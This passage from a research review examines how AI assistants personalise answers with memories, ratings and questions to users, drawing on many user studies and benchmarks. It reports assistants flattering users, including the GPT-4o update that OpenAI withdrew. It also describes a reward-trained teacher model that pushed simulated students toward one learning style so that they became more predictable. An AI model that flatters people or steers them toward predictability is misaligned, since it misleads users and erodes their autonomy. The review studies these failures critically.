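Participants also rated how likely each model was to know their preferences. The pooled model, which had no information about who was asking, scored 5.5 points higher than the base model. The prompted model scored 3.9 points lower than the base model, even though its prompt described the participant. In 79% of rounds, the first answer that participants found most personalised was also the one they liked best, so they may have assumed that good answers were personalised.

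In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants used a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations. Among them, the relationship-seeking versions were rated 13 points more personalised than the others. A user's sense that an assistant knows them is therefore weak evidence that personalisation is working.

### Answers that use a person's memories

Commercial assistants often personalise by adding facts about the user to the prompt. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this with 87 people, using questions they had really asked. Participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of 100 recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, the system retrieved nine memories, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered once with the memories and once without.

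The instructions for using the memories had three versions. The conservative version told the model to use them only when they would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary version to use them where they were relevant and appropriate, and the aggressive version to use them whenever possible. Participants saw both answers side by side and chose the one they would rather receive.

| Instruction and model | Preferred the answer with memories | About the same | Preferred the answer without |
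|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, all models | 43.3% | 16.1% | 40.6% |
| Ordinary, all models | 38.7% | 19.4% | 41.9% |
| Aggressive, all models | 34.6% | 16.2% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 9.8% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 15.4% | 36.5% |

With 821 judgements in total, the three-point differences under the conservative and ordinary instructions could easily be due to chance. The 15-point difference under the aggressive instruction is more likely to be real. The choice of model seems to matter even more, since people favoured memories by 12 points with Claude and opposed them by 29 with Gemini. However, no weighted average of these three rows gives the overall result for the ordinary instruction, so they need some caution.

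People often preferred the answer with memories and about as often preferred the one without, so memories may have improved some answers and made others worse. A system that used memories only when they helped could therefore do better than one that always or never used them. But test-retest agreement in this study was only 68%, so some of these choices were noise. Agreement was 74% where participants had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

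The results also aren't representative of everyday questions, because the researchers selected, from each participant's 100 pairs of answers, the 15 in which memories had changed the content most. For many everyday questions, the two answers would presumably have been nearly the same.

To find out what drove the choices, the researchers fitted a model to the 291 pairs with a clear preference. It correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people whose data was not used to fit it, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memories. The two strongest predictors were whether the answer with memories had more headings and whether it was longer, followed by the relevance of the memories and whether the answer's assumptions about the person were justified. So people judged personalised answers largely by the same qualities as any other answer, but they also cared whether the personal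 details were relevant and justified.

### Automatic judges and simulated users

Developers often use language models to judge answers because collecting judgements from real users is slow and expensive. On the clear-preference pairs, participants chose the answer with memories only 45% of the time, while a GPT-5.2 judge chose it 67% of the time and Skywork, a standard reward model, 81%. Both judges could see the memories and may have counted any use of them in an answer's favour. An assistant trained to score well with such a judge would learn to use memories more often than people want.

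The judges were also poor at predicting individual choices. GPT-5.2 matched participants' choices on 58% of pairs and Skywork on 53%, close to the 55% achieved by always picking the answer that didn't use memories. Without the memories in its input, Skywork no longer favoured the answers that used them, but its accuracy rose only to 59%.

Simulated users had a related weakness in *PRISM-X*, where GPT-4o played each participant using that person's demographics, instructions and description of their values. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same overall order as real people did, but they picked the real participant's favourite only 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. When GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations, it picked the favourite 40% of the time. Real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69%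 of the time, which is a rough ceiling for how well a simulation could do.

GPT-4o also ranked the pooled model above the personal one when it judged the real conversations, reversing the small difference that the experiment was meant to measure. In the conversations it simulated, it chose the model in first position as best 45% of the time and the one in last position 7% of the time. Its simulated users were far more flattering and talkative than the people they represented.

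Much of the evidence for methods such as PReF and SDPO comes from simulated users. *PRISM-X* suggests that tests with simulated users can show which of several models people generally prefer, but are much less reliable for showing that a model suits a particular person. Simulators trained on human behaviour may do better than GPT-4o, which is an old model.

### Too much personal information

Benchmarks for over-personalisation help explain why memories can make answers worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for three faults. The assistant may bring in irrelevant personal details, such as a love of hiking in a reply about tax. It may also agree with the user at the expense of the facts, or return to the same few details across different questions. The benchmark has 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people, and a language model scores the answers for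 the first two faults.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with different memory systems. Higher scores are better. The recall column comes from a separate test of whether the system can answer questions about past conversations.

| Memory system | Recall | Leaves out irrelevant details | Resists false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.9 | 81.0 |
| Plain search | 48.7 | 77.6 | 38.6 |
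| Mem0 | 6.1 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| MemU | 56.8 | 38.0 | 37.8 |
| MEMOS | 77.9 | 42.7 | 39.2 |

Hu and colleagues report that memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and memory system. Part of this drop is inevitable, because an assistant without memory can't mention details it doesn't have. Comparing the memory systems is more informative. MEMOS had the best recall but was much worse than plain search at leaving out irrelevant details. Mem0 also inserted irrelevant details despite very poor recall, so better recall can't fully explain why these systems insert them.

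The memory systems often retrieved memories even when none were relevant. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjustment for length. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that models had difficulty leaving out irrelevant memories even when prompted to judge whether each one applied.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on two of these faults. In 200 cases, memories from one part of a user's life could wrongly affect an answer about another. In 200 more, the question had an objective answer, but the memories included a belief or claim that might sway the model. The median model failed 53% of the first group and about 97% of the second.

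These figures are not estimates of how often users will see such failures, because the researchers searched for questions that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. If the three answers failed independently, a 53% failure rate would mean that 22% of individual answers were bad. Failures on the same question probably tend to occur together, so the share of bad answers to these questions should be between 22% and 53%.

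Another 100 cases required the model to use a memory, so a model could not do well by ignoring all its memories. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the two faults, at 4% and 59%, but failed to use helpful memories fully in 23% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro failed to use them fully in only 4% of cases, but its failure rates on the two faults were 59.5% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use helpful memories fully in 2% of cases and let memories affect unrelated answers in 18%, so a model can, at least to some extent, both use helpful memories and ignore irrelevant ones.

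Filtering memories by their similarity to the question can reduce both kinds of failure, but it also removes helpful memories. A hiker's bad knee, for example, is relevant to a question about a walking holiday even if the question doesn't mention knees. In one test, a strict filter cut the first kind of failure from 50% to 0% and the second from 88% to 14%, but raised the failure rate on helpful memories from 20% to 97%. An instruction to separate directly relevant, loosely relevant and irrelevant memories, and not to treat the user's opinions as facts, gave a better balance between preventing the first two failures and using helpful memories.

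### Personalisation over several days

Personalised answers might seem intrusive at first and become welcome with use, or the reverse. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first had no personal information, the second had summaries of the person's earlier sessions, and the third had a profile based on a long survey about the person's personality, life and interests.

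Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it made no detectable difference to how close they felt to the chatbot or how useful, competent or appropriate they found it. Repeated use had a larger effect. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session in every group, or 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth, while the groups' averages differed by at most 0.06. Ratings of usefulness and competence also rose. If satisfaction rose in the week after a company launched a memory feature, the company could easily attribute the increase to the feature when it was due to familiarity.

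After the first session, participants with either personalised version were less inclined to follow the chatbot's suggestions. The version with session summaries had no earlier sessions to draw on, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference, rather than any personal information. The gap for the survey version roughly halved by the fifth day.

The two kinds of personalisation also had different effects. With session summaries, the number of personal details people revealed grew faster over the five days, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. People whose assistant used the survey profile remained as comfortable asking friends and experts for advice as they had been before the study, while people in the other two groups became less comfortable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant with a ready-made profile seems more like a machine,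 while one that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and so replaces people more easily. The study didn't test this explanation, and it measured so many outcomes that some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had no detectable effect on the chatbot's appeal or on participants' emotional and social health. Participants did notice the feature, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without it. However, memory shifted their view of the chatbot about 3 points from tool towards friend and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious to them.

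*Not Forgotten* (2026), a smaller study, had a more favourable result. Its 43 participants rated a talking robot head with and without a memory of them. The version with memory scored higher for sociability (4.40 against 3.77), with the clearest gains in warmth and trustworthiness, and was rated no more disturbing. Everyone rated both versions, which makes a difference easier to notice than in the longer trials, where each person used only one.

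### Why the results differ

The apparent value of personalisation depends heavily on what the personalised model is compared with. In *PRISM-X*, the personal model gained 5.8 points over the base model but only 1.5 over the pooled one. The volunteers' 67% preference for PReF's answers over GPT-4o's default ones reflects the same kind of comparison as the 5.8-point gain, because their study had no pooled version. Studies that compare a personalised model only with an untrained or default one can't show how much of the gain comes from knowing the individual.

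The method of personalisation also matters. Training on ratings lets a system adjust its style without mentioning anything about the user. A memory in the prompt is more noticeable, and the benchmarks show that models tend to use it whether or not it helps. The large differences between Claude and Gemini, and between conservative and aggressive instructions, suggest that some of the harm comes from how current models handle memories and could be fixed.

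The kind of information used to personalise an answer probably also matters. A stored food allergy can prevent a useless recipe, whereas a user's profession adds little to a general overview of a topic. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) studied 20 people who used ChatGPT's memory for software work. Participants liked personalisation when it saved effort or supplied relevant information, but some found it unhelpful because they already knew what they wanted. Participants also tended to prefer memory about the project to memory about themselves.

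The evidence suggests that personalisation helps most when an answer depends on a fact that the user would otherwise have to repeat. There is much weaker evidence that it generally improves style beyond what pooled training provides.

### Liking an answer and being served by it

Even a clear preference for personalised answers wouldn't establish premise 5. In *PRISM-X*, a language model scored every conversation for several traits on a ten-point scale. The two trained models scored 0.46 points higher than the other two for specificity, but also 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking. With length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

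Multiplying these figures gives a rough predicted rating gain of 2.2 points for the increase in specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. Specific answers are probably more useful, but the increase in sycophancy alone predicts almost as large a gain as the whole difference between the personal and pooled models. These correlations don't prove that flattery caused the higher ratings, but they do show that a gain of one or two points is too small to count as evidence of benefit unless researchers also check what changed in the answers.

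Blind comparisons can also understate the benefit of personalisation. A low-income student may find a paragraph about the Pell Grant dull and rate the answer no higher for it, yet gain thousands of dollars by using the information. Personalisation could be most valuable in cases like this.

The longer trials came closer to measuring benefit and found little. In the DeepMind trial, personalisation had no detectable effect on participants' regret or their confidence in handling their own problems. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no detectable effect on emotional and social health. Both trials personalised conversations about feelings, relationships or politics, where benefit is hard to measure. Tasks with a checkable result, such as learning a skill or completing a benefits application, would be a better test.

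Serving people well also means giving them a say in what information about them the system uses. *PRISM-X* asked participants how useful and comfortable they found six sources of personal information, and whether each left them in control. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, instructions they had written themselves scored about 76 and their ratings of answers scored 73. Chat history, which many memory features rely on, scored 64. Psychological traits scored 50, and facial expressions or eye movements scored 36.

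## Keeping the user in the loop by asking, correcting and editing

Many of the errors described so far occur because a system guesses something that the user could have told it. In HorizonBench, for example, two recent models scored 22 and 11 points higher when one sentence stated how a preference had changed. Users can supply such information by answering the system's questions, correcting its answers, or editing what it stores about them. Researchers call this having a human in the loop. It lets users adjust the level of personalisation as they go, so the developer doesn't have to set it in advance.

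Each form of involvement suits some kinds of instability better than others.

| What the user does | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question about the current request | A preference that depends on the situation | That the user has no view, if the question forces a choice |
| Reflects on examples and reasons | A preference that the user has not fully formed | Influence from the system's own suggestions |
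| Says whether a stored preference still holds | A lasting change | Changes that never prompt the system to ask |
| Edits or deletes a memory | A mistaken or outdated entry | Entries that the user never sees |
| Turns memory off for one conversation | A situation that the profile doesn't fit | Memories that would have helped |

None of them reliably detects an influenced preference, because someone who has come to like flattery will probably confirm it when asked.

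### Rewarding a model for learning about the user

A model trained only on how good a conversation was overall gets little guidance about which early questions made it good. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, added a reward at every turn for learning about the user. In their main experiment, a language model taught simulated students, who each preferred one of two styles of lesson. After every reply from the student, a second model read the conversation and estimated the probability of each style. The teacher then received

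reward = probability of the student's true style now − probability one turn earlier

A question that raises this probability from 50% to 90% gets a reward of 0.4. Over a whole conversation, the rewards add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the teacher gains nothing by prolonging the conversation. Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the teacher at each turn for the probability itself, minus the 50% expected from guessing. A teacher that reaches 90% then gets another 0.4 for every further turn, and the models trained this way did prolong their conversations.

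In comparisons with an ordinarily trained teacher, an automatic judge rated the teacher trained with the first reward as more personal 75% of the time, but rated its conversations as better overall only 40% of the time. Rewarding the increase in log probability gave a better balance, with 74% for personalisation and 57.5% for quality.

A reward for certainty alone had a worse side effect. The teacher received it when the second model became more confident about the student's style, even if that model was wrong. The teacher learned to push students towards one style, and in one conversation it insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. This is a concern for real products because developers can check a guess only if they already know the user's true preference. Certainty is easier to measure, but a system can increase it by making users more predictable.

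The students were simulated, and their preferences stayed fixed within each conversation. The experiment therefore supports asking as a way to learn about a new user, but it doesn't show whether a curious model would detect a change in a known user's preferences.

### Choosing which question to ask

A system can also calculate in advance how much each possible question would tell it. Choosing questions this way, with each choice taking earlier replies into account, is adaptive questioning. It uses Bayes' rule:

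new belief in a possibility ∝ chance of this reply if the possibility is true × old belief

The symbol ∝ means that the system rescales the results so that its beliefs add up to 100%. Its remaining uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ b × log₂ b

where b is the belief in each possibility. With two possibilities, H is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when the system is certain. The best question by this measure is the one that reduces H most on average.

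Suppose half of a user's requests are for work and half are about a hobby, and the user wants a short answer to 90% of the work requests but only 10% of the hobby requests. If the system knows this but can't tell which kind a new request is, the chance that the user wants a short answer is 50%, and H is 1 bit. The table compares three questions the system could ask, assuming that the user says truthfully whether the request is for work, and that a direct question about length gets the right reply 95% of the time.

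| Question | Chance that the user wants a short answer, after the reply | Remaining uncertainty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you generally prefer short answers?" | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| "Is this for work?" | 90% or 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| "Would you like a short answer this time?" | 95% or 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The general question is useless for this user, although it would work well for somebody with one fixed preference. The direct question reveals the most about length. But if tone and format also depend on the situation, asking about work could reveal the user's preferences for all three.

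The calculation also depends on how reliable the system is set to treat replies as being. If that setting is 95%, a random reply from a user with no preference will lead the system to assign a probability close to 1 to a preference the user doesn't have. This is another reason to offer "no preference" as an option.

A question can also reveal a lot about a person without improving the answer. In a second task by Wan and colleagues, simulated users had 20 attributes, such as age, job and hobbies, but only five affected which exercise plan suited them. A scripted adviser that always chose the best next step succeeded in 88% of cases. An adviser that tried only to learn as much as possible about the person could waste most of its questions on the other 15 attributes.

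### Helping people work out what they want

Sometimes a user can't answer a direct question because they haven't thought about it. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, tested a dialogue that helps people form a view first. It worked as follows:

1. Show the person a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and ask them to explain whether each is acceptable.
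2. Have a language model guess which features the person is judging by, and suggest others they might consider.
3. Let the person revise their explanations.
4. Ask about the example on which the model is least certain.
5. Put all of this into the prompt of a language model, which then judges new examples on the person's behalf.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples in a small grid world was respectful to its neighbours. They disagreed a lot. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while others considered seven features. The second study asked nine people what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable accident, and they agreed with each other somewhat more.

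The table shows how well each method predicted people's judgements. For the first study, the figures give equal weight to acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Respectful behaviour | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue with a few examples | 68% | 65% |
| Neural network trained on one person's 30 judgements | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everybody's judgements | 48% | 77% |

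In the first study, the dialogue with four examples from one person beat a collective model trained on 630 judgements, but in the second, the collective model was better. As with partial pooling, other people's judgements are useful evidence about a user only to the extent that they agree with that user. On topics that divide people, a few questions can be more useful than hundreds of other people's answers, so the right level of personalisation may differ between topics within the same product.

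Comparing the dialogue with the collective model isn't entirely fair, because the dialogue used a large language model and the collective model was a small neural network. It is safer to compare the individual and collective neural networks. The individual one scored 11 points higher in the first study and 2 points higher in the second. When the networks in the second study learned from images instead of a list of features, the individual one scored 67% and the collective one still scored 77%. So pooling helped most when people agreed and the task was hard to learn from 30 examples. These studies illustrate the principle but give only a rough measure of it, because they were small, their tasks were quite unlike chatting, and the tasks differed in more than the level of agreement.

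The dialogue needed few examples but took longer than judging examples without explanation. It took an average of 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second, while people judged 50 examples without explanation in 14 and 12 minutes respectively. At that rate, 30 examples would have taken about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. In the second study, which was about driving, 30 judgements without explanation produced a more accurate model than the dialogue did.

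Many participants in the first study began with a simple idea of respect and revised it as they reflected on the examples and the model's suggestions. This may be what someone with a half-formed preference needs, but it means the system helped form the preference it then predicted. Blair and colleagues collected the test judgements straight after the dialogue, so we don't know whether the new views lasted. A system could check by asking again later without repeating its suggestions.

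### Checking whether a profile still holds

When a user rejects an answer that fits their stored profile, the system has to decide whether the profile is wrong. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, propose that the system discuss this with the user in an "alignment dialogue". In their example, John tells a fitness assistant that he no longer likes his exercise schedule. The assistant asks whether he has lost motivation. He explains that he only wants more variety, so the assistant adds swimming.

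The dialogue is useful because the same complaint can have several causes. The profile may have been wrong from the start, or the assistant may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct profile. The circumstances may be unusual, such as rain on a running day, or John may be tired or stressed. The assistant should replace the lasting entry in his profile only if his goals have changed.

Chen and colleagues showed written dialogues of this kind to 13 people in two focus groups and asked them to imagine themselves as John. Most disliked it when the assistant probed for deeper reasons, and they found some of its remarks about John's values sarcastic. They also found it "weird" when the assistant asked whether skipping an activity was a one-time exception, even though asking this is the most direct way to tell a passing exception from a lasting change.

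The reaction may not be typical, because there were so few participants and they all read scripts instead of using an assistant. Still, they preferred an assistant that suggested an alternative to one that simply accepted the refusal, which points to a gentler way of checking. An assistant could answer briefly and offer to keep doing so from now on. The user gets the requested answer straight away and can ignore the offer if the request was a one-off.

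### What assistants offered in late 2026

The main consumer assistants rely more on letting users inspect and change stored memories. OpenAI has gradually made ChatGPT's memory more automatic. According to its announcement *Dreaming* (June 2026), the original 2024 version saved notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". In 2025, the company added a background process that learns from past chats, and the 2026 version builds on this to maintain a summary of the user. It also updates facts as time passes, so a note about a trip planned for July becomes a note about a past trip. This works for facts with a date, but less well for changes in taste, which rarely have one.

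The late October 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes several ways for users to intervene. They can type a correction to the summary, delete memories, or choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting its source. Below some answers, a list shows which past chats, memories or files contributed, and users can mark some of these as irrelevant, which could help with over-personalisation. They can also open a temporary chat that doesn't use their memories or custom instructions.

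These controls are incomplete. OpenAI says that the summary may omit things ChatGPT remembers, and that the list of sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so a user may have to delete a fact in several places to remove it completely.

Anthropic offers similar controls for Claude. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic explains that Claude adds topics to its memory during a conversation without being told to, and that users can view and edit what it has saved. According to Anthropic's help pages, users can also pause the memory, erase it, or turn it off for a single chat. Turning it off for a single chat suits a request that the profile doesn't fit, because Claude neither uses its memories in that chat nor saves anything from it.

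TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* reports that memory is on by default for Claude's Free, Pro and Max users. It also reports that, while memory is on, users can't keep memories from ordinary chats separate from those in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for carrying out work tasks. Someone who wants different treatment at work and at home would therefore have to rely on Claude to apply each memory in the right place.

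### Who decides what the system remembers

In practice, the system writes most memories without a request from the user. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people in the United States and Europe who had donated their chat histories. The researchers looked for requests in the message before each memory by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 memories (4%) followed a request, and 55 of the 80 people never asked for a memory.

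A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), found nearly the same share elsewhere. It classified more than 95% of memory updates for 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan as automatic. Its search covered several languages and allowed for spelling mistakes, so requests missed because of language or spelling probably don't explain the result.

The 96% may still understate how much say users had. Someone who writes "from now on, use metric units" clearly wants the system to keep using them, but the sentence contains none of the trigger words that Dash and colleagues list. They also judged that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had written.

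The greater risk for personalisation is that the system stores a state as a trait, turning an accurate record of one moment into a lasting description of the person. About half the memories in the smaller study contained psychological information, such as emotions, desires or beliefs. One example describes a user's fear of failure in major career decisions, which might be a lasting trait or the mood of one difficult week. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT tended to turn temporary symptoms into permanent diagnoses.

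Users could correct such entries, but neither of these studies counted how often people open the settings to edit or delete a memory. The low rate of requests suggests that most people don't manage their profiles, though it could also mean that they are satisfied with what the system saves. When *PRISM-X* showed participants their old instructions and invited changes, 47% edited them. The participants were paid and had written the text themselves, but the result suggests that people will edit a profile when they are shown it. Occasionally asking users to review a few important entries might therefore work better than adding another page of settings.

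### How much asking people will accept

Answering an assistant's questions takes time and attention, and people differ in how much they will tolerate. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark that tests whether assistants can learn such preferences. Each of its four simulated users, based on television characters, has 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, including how it should ask for missing information and when it may act without permission. Each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life, and the two differ in about a third of cases. The assistant works with each user for 99 sessions over four simulated months, during which five of the settings change.

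Without memory, the assistants chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. The best memory system, a text file of notes, raised this to 59.2%, while three systems that search past conversations stayed at about 50%. Their searches usually returned the content of earlier tasks and missed the user's complaints about how the assistant behaved. The text file helped assistants follow changes in preferences, but often led them to apply a work preference at home or a home preference at work. When a preference differed between contexts, assistants with the text file chose correctly in both only 14% of the time, compared with 22% for assistants without memory.

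When the researchers told the assistants exactly how a user wanted them to collect missing information, the assistants mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions, although the benchmark's title suggests that assistants ask too much. More generally, the assistants almost always chose the right setting once told it, but on the five hardest settings only 59% of their replies followed it well. Even an explicit correction from the user may therefore not be enough to override a model's habits.

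Li and colleagues treat needless questions as a burden but don't measure that burden on real people. The complaints in the focus groups and the 16-minute dialogues are more direct evidence of it. Together they suggest that short, occasional questions about the task at hand are better than long interviews about the user.

### Why a quick thumbs-up can mislead

Developers can avoid most of this effort by collecting one-click ratings, but these can teach a model the wrong behaviour. OpenAI learned this from a GPT-4o update that it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

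The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

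A small extra reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward model scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and a model of thumbs-up ratings scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two scores, the flattering answer comes out ahead once the ratings model gets more than 23% of the weight.

OpenAI's other checks did not stop the release. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before release and gave more weight to the favourable results. The trial was not an independent check because, like the ratings, it largely measured whether people liked the answers.

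User feedback is still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a written correction also explains what. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the answer was correct, that it was pleasant, or that it agreed with the user. A system that treats every thumbs-up as a request for more of the same will confuse these three meanings.

### When a question is worth asking

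A simple rule is to ask when the expected gain from a better answer exceeds the cost of the interruption. Suppose there are two possible answers and the system's best guess suits the user with probability p. If it asks first, it gives the right answer with probability r. Let L be what an unsuitable answer costs the user and c the cost of the question. The system should ask if

L × (r − p) > c

All the figures in the table are illustrative, including the assumptions that a question takes the user 10 seconds and leads to the right answer 95% of the time.

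| Decision | Chance that the best guess is right | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected gain from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an answer for a new user | 60% | 1 minute | 21 seconds | Yes |
| Length of an answer for a familiar user | 90% | 1 minute | 3 seconds | No |
| Tone of an email that the assistant will send for a familiar user | 90% | 30 minutes | 90 seconds | Yes |

So far, the rule counts only the current request. If the user's reply also helps with later requests, the gain is larger, especially when the preference is stable. If the benefit for each request is f times the benefit for the one before, with f below 1, the total gain is L × (r − p) / (1 − f). For the familiar user in the second row, this is 30 seconds if f is 0.9, which justifies the question, but only 6 seconds if f is 0.5. The less stable the preference, the more the current answer has to matter for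 the question to be worth asking.

The same calculation shows when a long dialogue is worthwhile. If 16 minutes of reflection raised the share of suitable answers by 20 percentage points, and each unsuitable answer wasted a minute, the user would save 12 seconds per answer on average. The user would recover the 16 minutes after 80 answers, if the preference lasted that long.

If a user has no preference between two answers, L is zero and any question wastes their time. Making mistakes easy to correct also reduces the need to ask. If the new user in the first row could switch to a shorter version with one click, a wrong guess might waste 15 seconds instead of a minute. The expected gain from asking would fall to about 5 seconds, so the system should just answer.

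L is the hardest quantity to estimate. A developer can measure how long people spend rewriting a request, but a flattered user may never ask for a rewrite, and someone who receives a plausible but wrong answer may not notice. A system that estimates L only from complaints would set it near zero in these cases and so would not ask the user anything.

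## What should stay the same for every user

Some requests shouldn't change an answer, however sure the user is about them. Someone who has believed for years that the Earth is flat may want an assistant that agrees, but an answer that agreed would be false. The preference still satisfies the first four premises, because it is real and lasting, a system can easily learn it, and the assistant did nothing to create it.

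Developers therefore have to decide which parts of an answer may differ between users. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between adapting an answer's style, using knowledge about the user, and adopting the user's values. Its proposals would let people have a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist one, and political views could vary only within the limits of liberal democracy. The table applies a similar division to a single answer.

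| Part of the answer | What can vary between users | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Length, tone and format | The meaning |
| Content | Which facts come first and how much explanation they get | Whether the statements are true and nothing important is missing |
| Values | Which considerations get the most weight in advice | A fair account of what other people think |
| Safety | The wording of a warning | Whether the user learns about a serious danger |

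### Three tiers of limits

Kirk and colleagues wrote their paper before ChatGPT and its competitors began personalising their answers. The paper starts by listing the possible benefits and risks of personalisation.

| | Possible benefits | Possible risks |
|---|---|---|
| For individuals | Faster help, more useful answers, more control, companionship | The effort of giving feedback, over-reliance, reinforced beliefs, profiling, treating the system as human, loss of privacy |
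| For society | Better access for people whom current models serve badly, representation of more values, wider participation in shaping models, higher productivity | Unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, job losses, environmental costs |

Many of the risks of personalisation come from the same features as its benefits. An assistant that knows a user's culture can help plan a suitable wedding without a long briefing, but one that guesses the culture from where the user lives is profiling them. A more useful assistant is also easier to rely on too much.

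Kirk and colleagues then propose three tiers of limits. Nobody can use a lower tier to override a higher one.

| Tier | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| One | The law, which the company providing the model must apply | Content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence |
| Two | The company providing the model or the application | Optional limits and requirements, such as presenting several views on legalising cannabis |
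| Three | The user | Personal preferences, within the limits of the other two tiers |

The framework establishes who has the final say, but Kirk and colleagues don't specify which limits belong in which tier, apart from placing illegal content in Tier One. They recognise that a company can't enforce its limits on a model that anyone can download and modify, and that a system which adapts continually to each user is hard to audit.

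Later evidence supports some of these concerns more than others. One was that users would have to supply feedback, but ChatGPT now writes nearly all its memories without being asked. This saves users effort but makes profiling a bigger problem, because many of those memories describe the user's psychology. Personalisation has made models only modestly more useful so far, at least for style. In *PRISM-X*, training on an individual user's data barely improved on training on pooled data.

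*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, which readily affirms the user's views, can make political opinions more extreme. Whether millions of such conversations polarise a society is a much harder question that remains unanswered and largely untested.

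### Which rules a user can change

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority.

| Level | Who or what can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, within a conversation | Never encourage self-harm |
| System | OpenAI | Speak only in the preset voice |
| Developer | OpenAI, or a company building on the model | Include a short disclaimer in medical advice |
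| User | Any of these, or the user by asking explicitly | Don't lie or flatter |
| Guideline | Any of these, or hints such as the user's history | Avoid swearing |

OpenAI also promises that personalisation in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, will never override anything above the guideline level. The reasoning, given in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that tone can adapt to hints, but truthfulness and objectivity should change only when somebody explicitly asks, so that the change is visible.

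The three-tier framework does not make this distinction between what a user requests and what a system infers. The distinction is useful when preferences are unstable. A system might conclude from three thumbs-up ratings that a user likes agreement, but the ratings may be noise or reflect an unusual mood. Under OpenAI's rules, this mistake could make the assistant's tone too warm, but it shouldn't change the facts the assistant states.

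Some of the boundaries are debatable. In the October 2025 version, expressing uncertainty is a guideline, so a user's history could in principle lead the assistant to hedge less. Dropping "I think" from a claim with a 60% chance of being right changes more than the style, because the user may act on it with too much confidence. The higher-level rule against lying also requires the assistant to make uncertainty clear where necessary, which should limit the problem.

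Some of OpenAI's unchangeable rules also go well beyond illegal content. A root rule forbids the model from forming any relationship with the user that undermines their capacity or desire for human relationships. In the three-tier framework, this would be a company's optional restriction, but OpenAI gives it the same standing as its rules against serious crimes.

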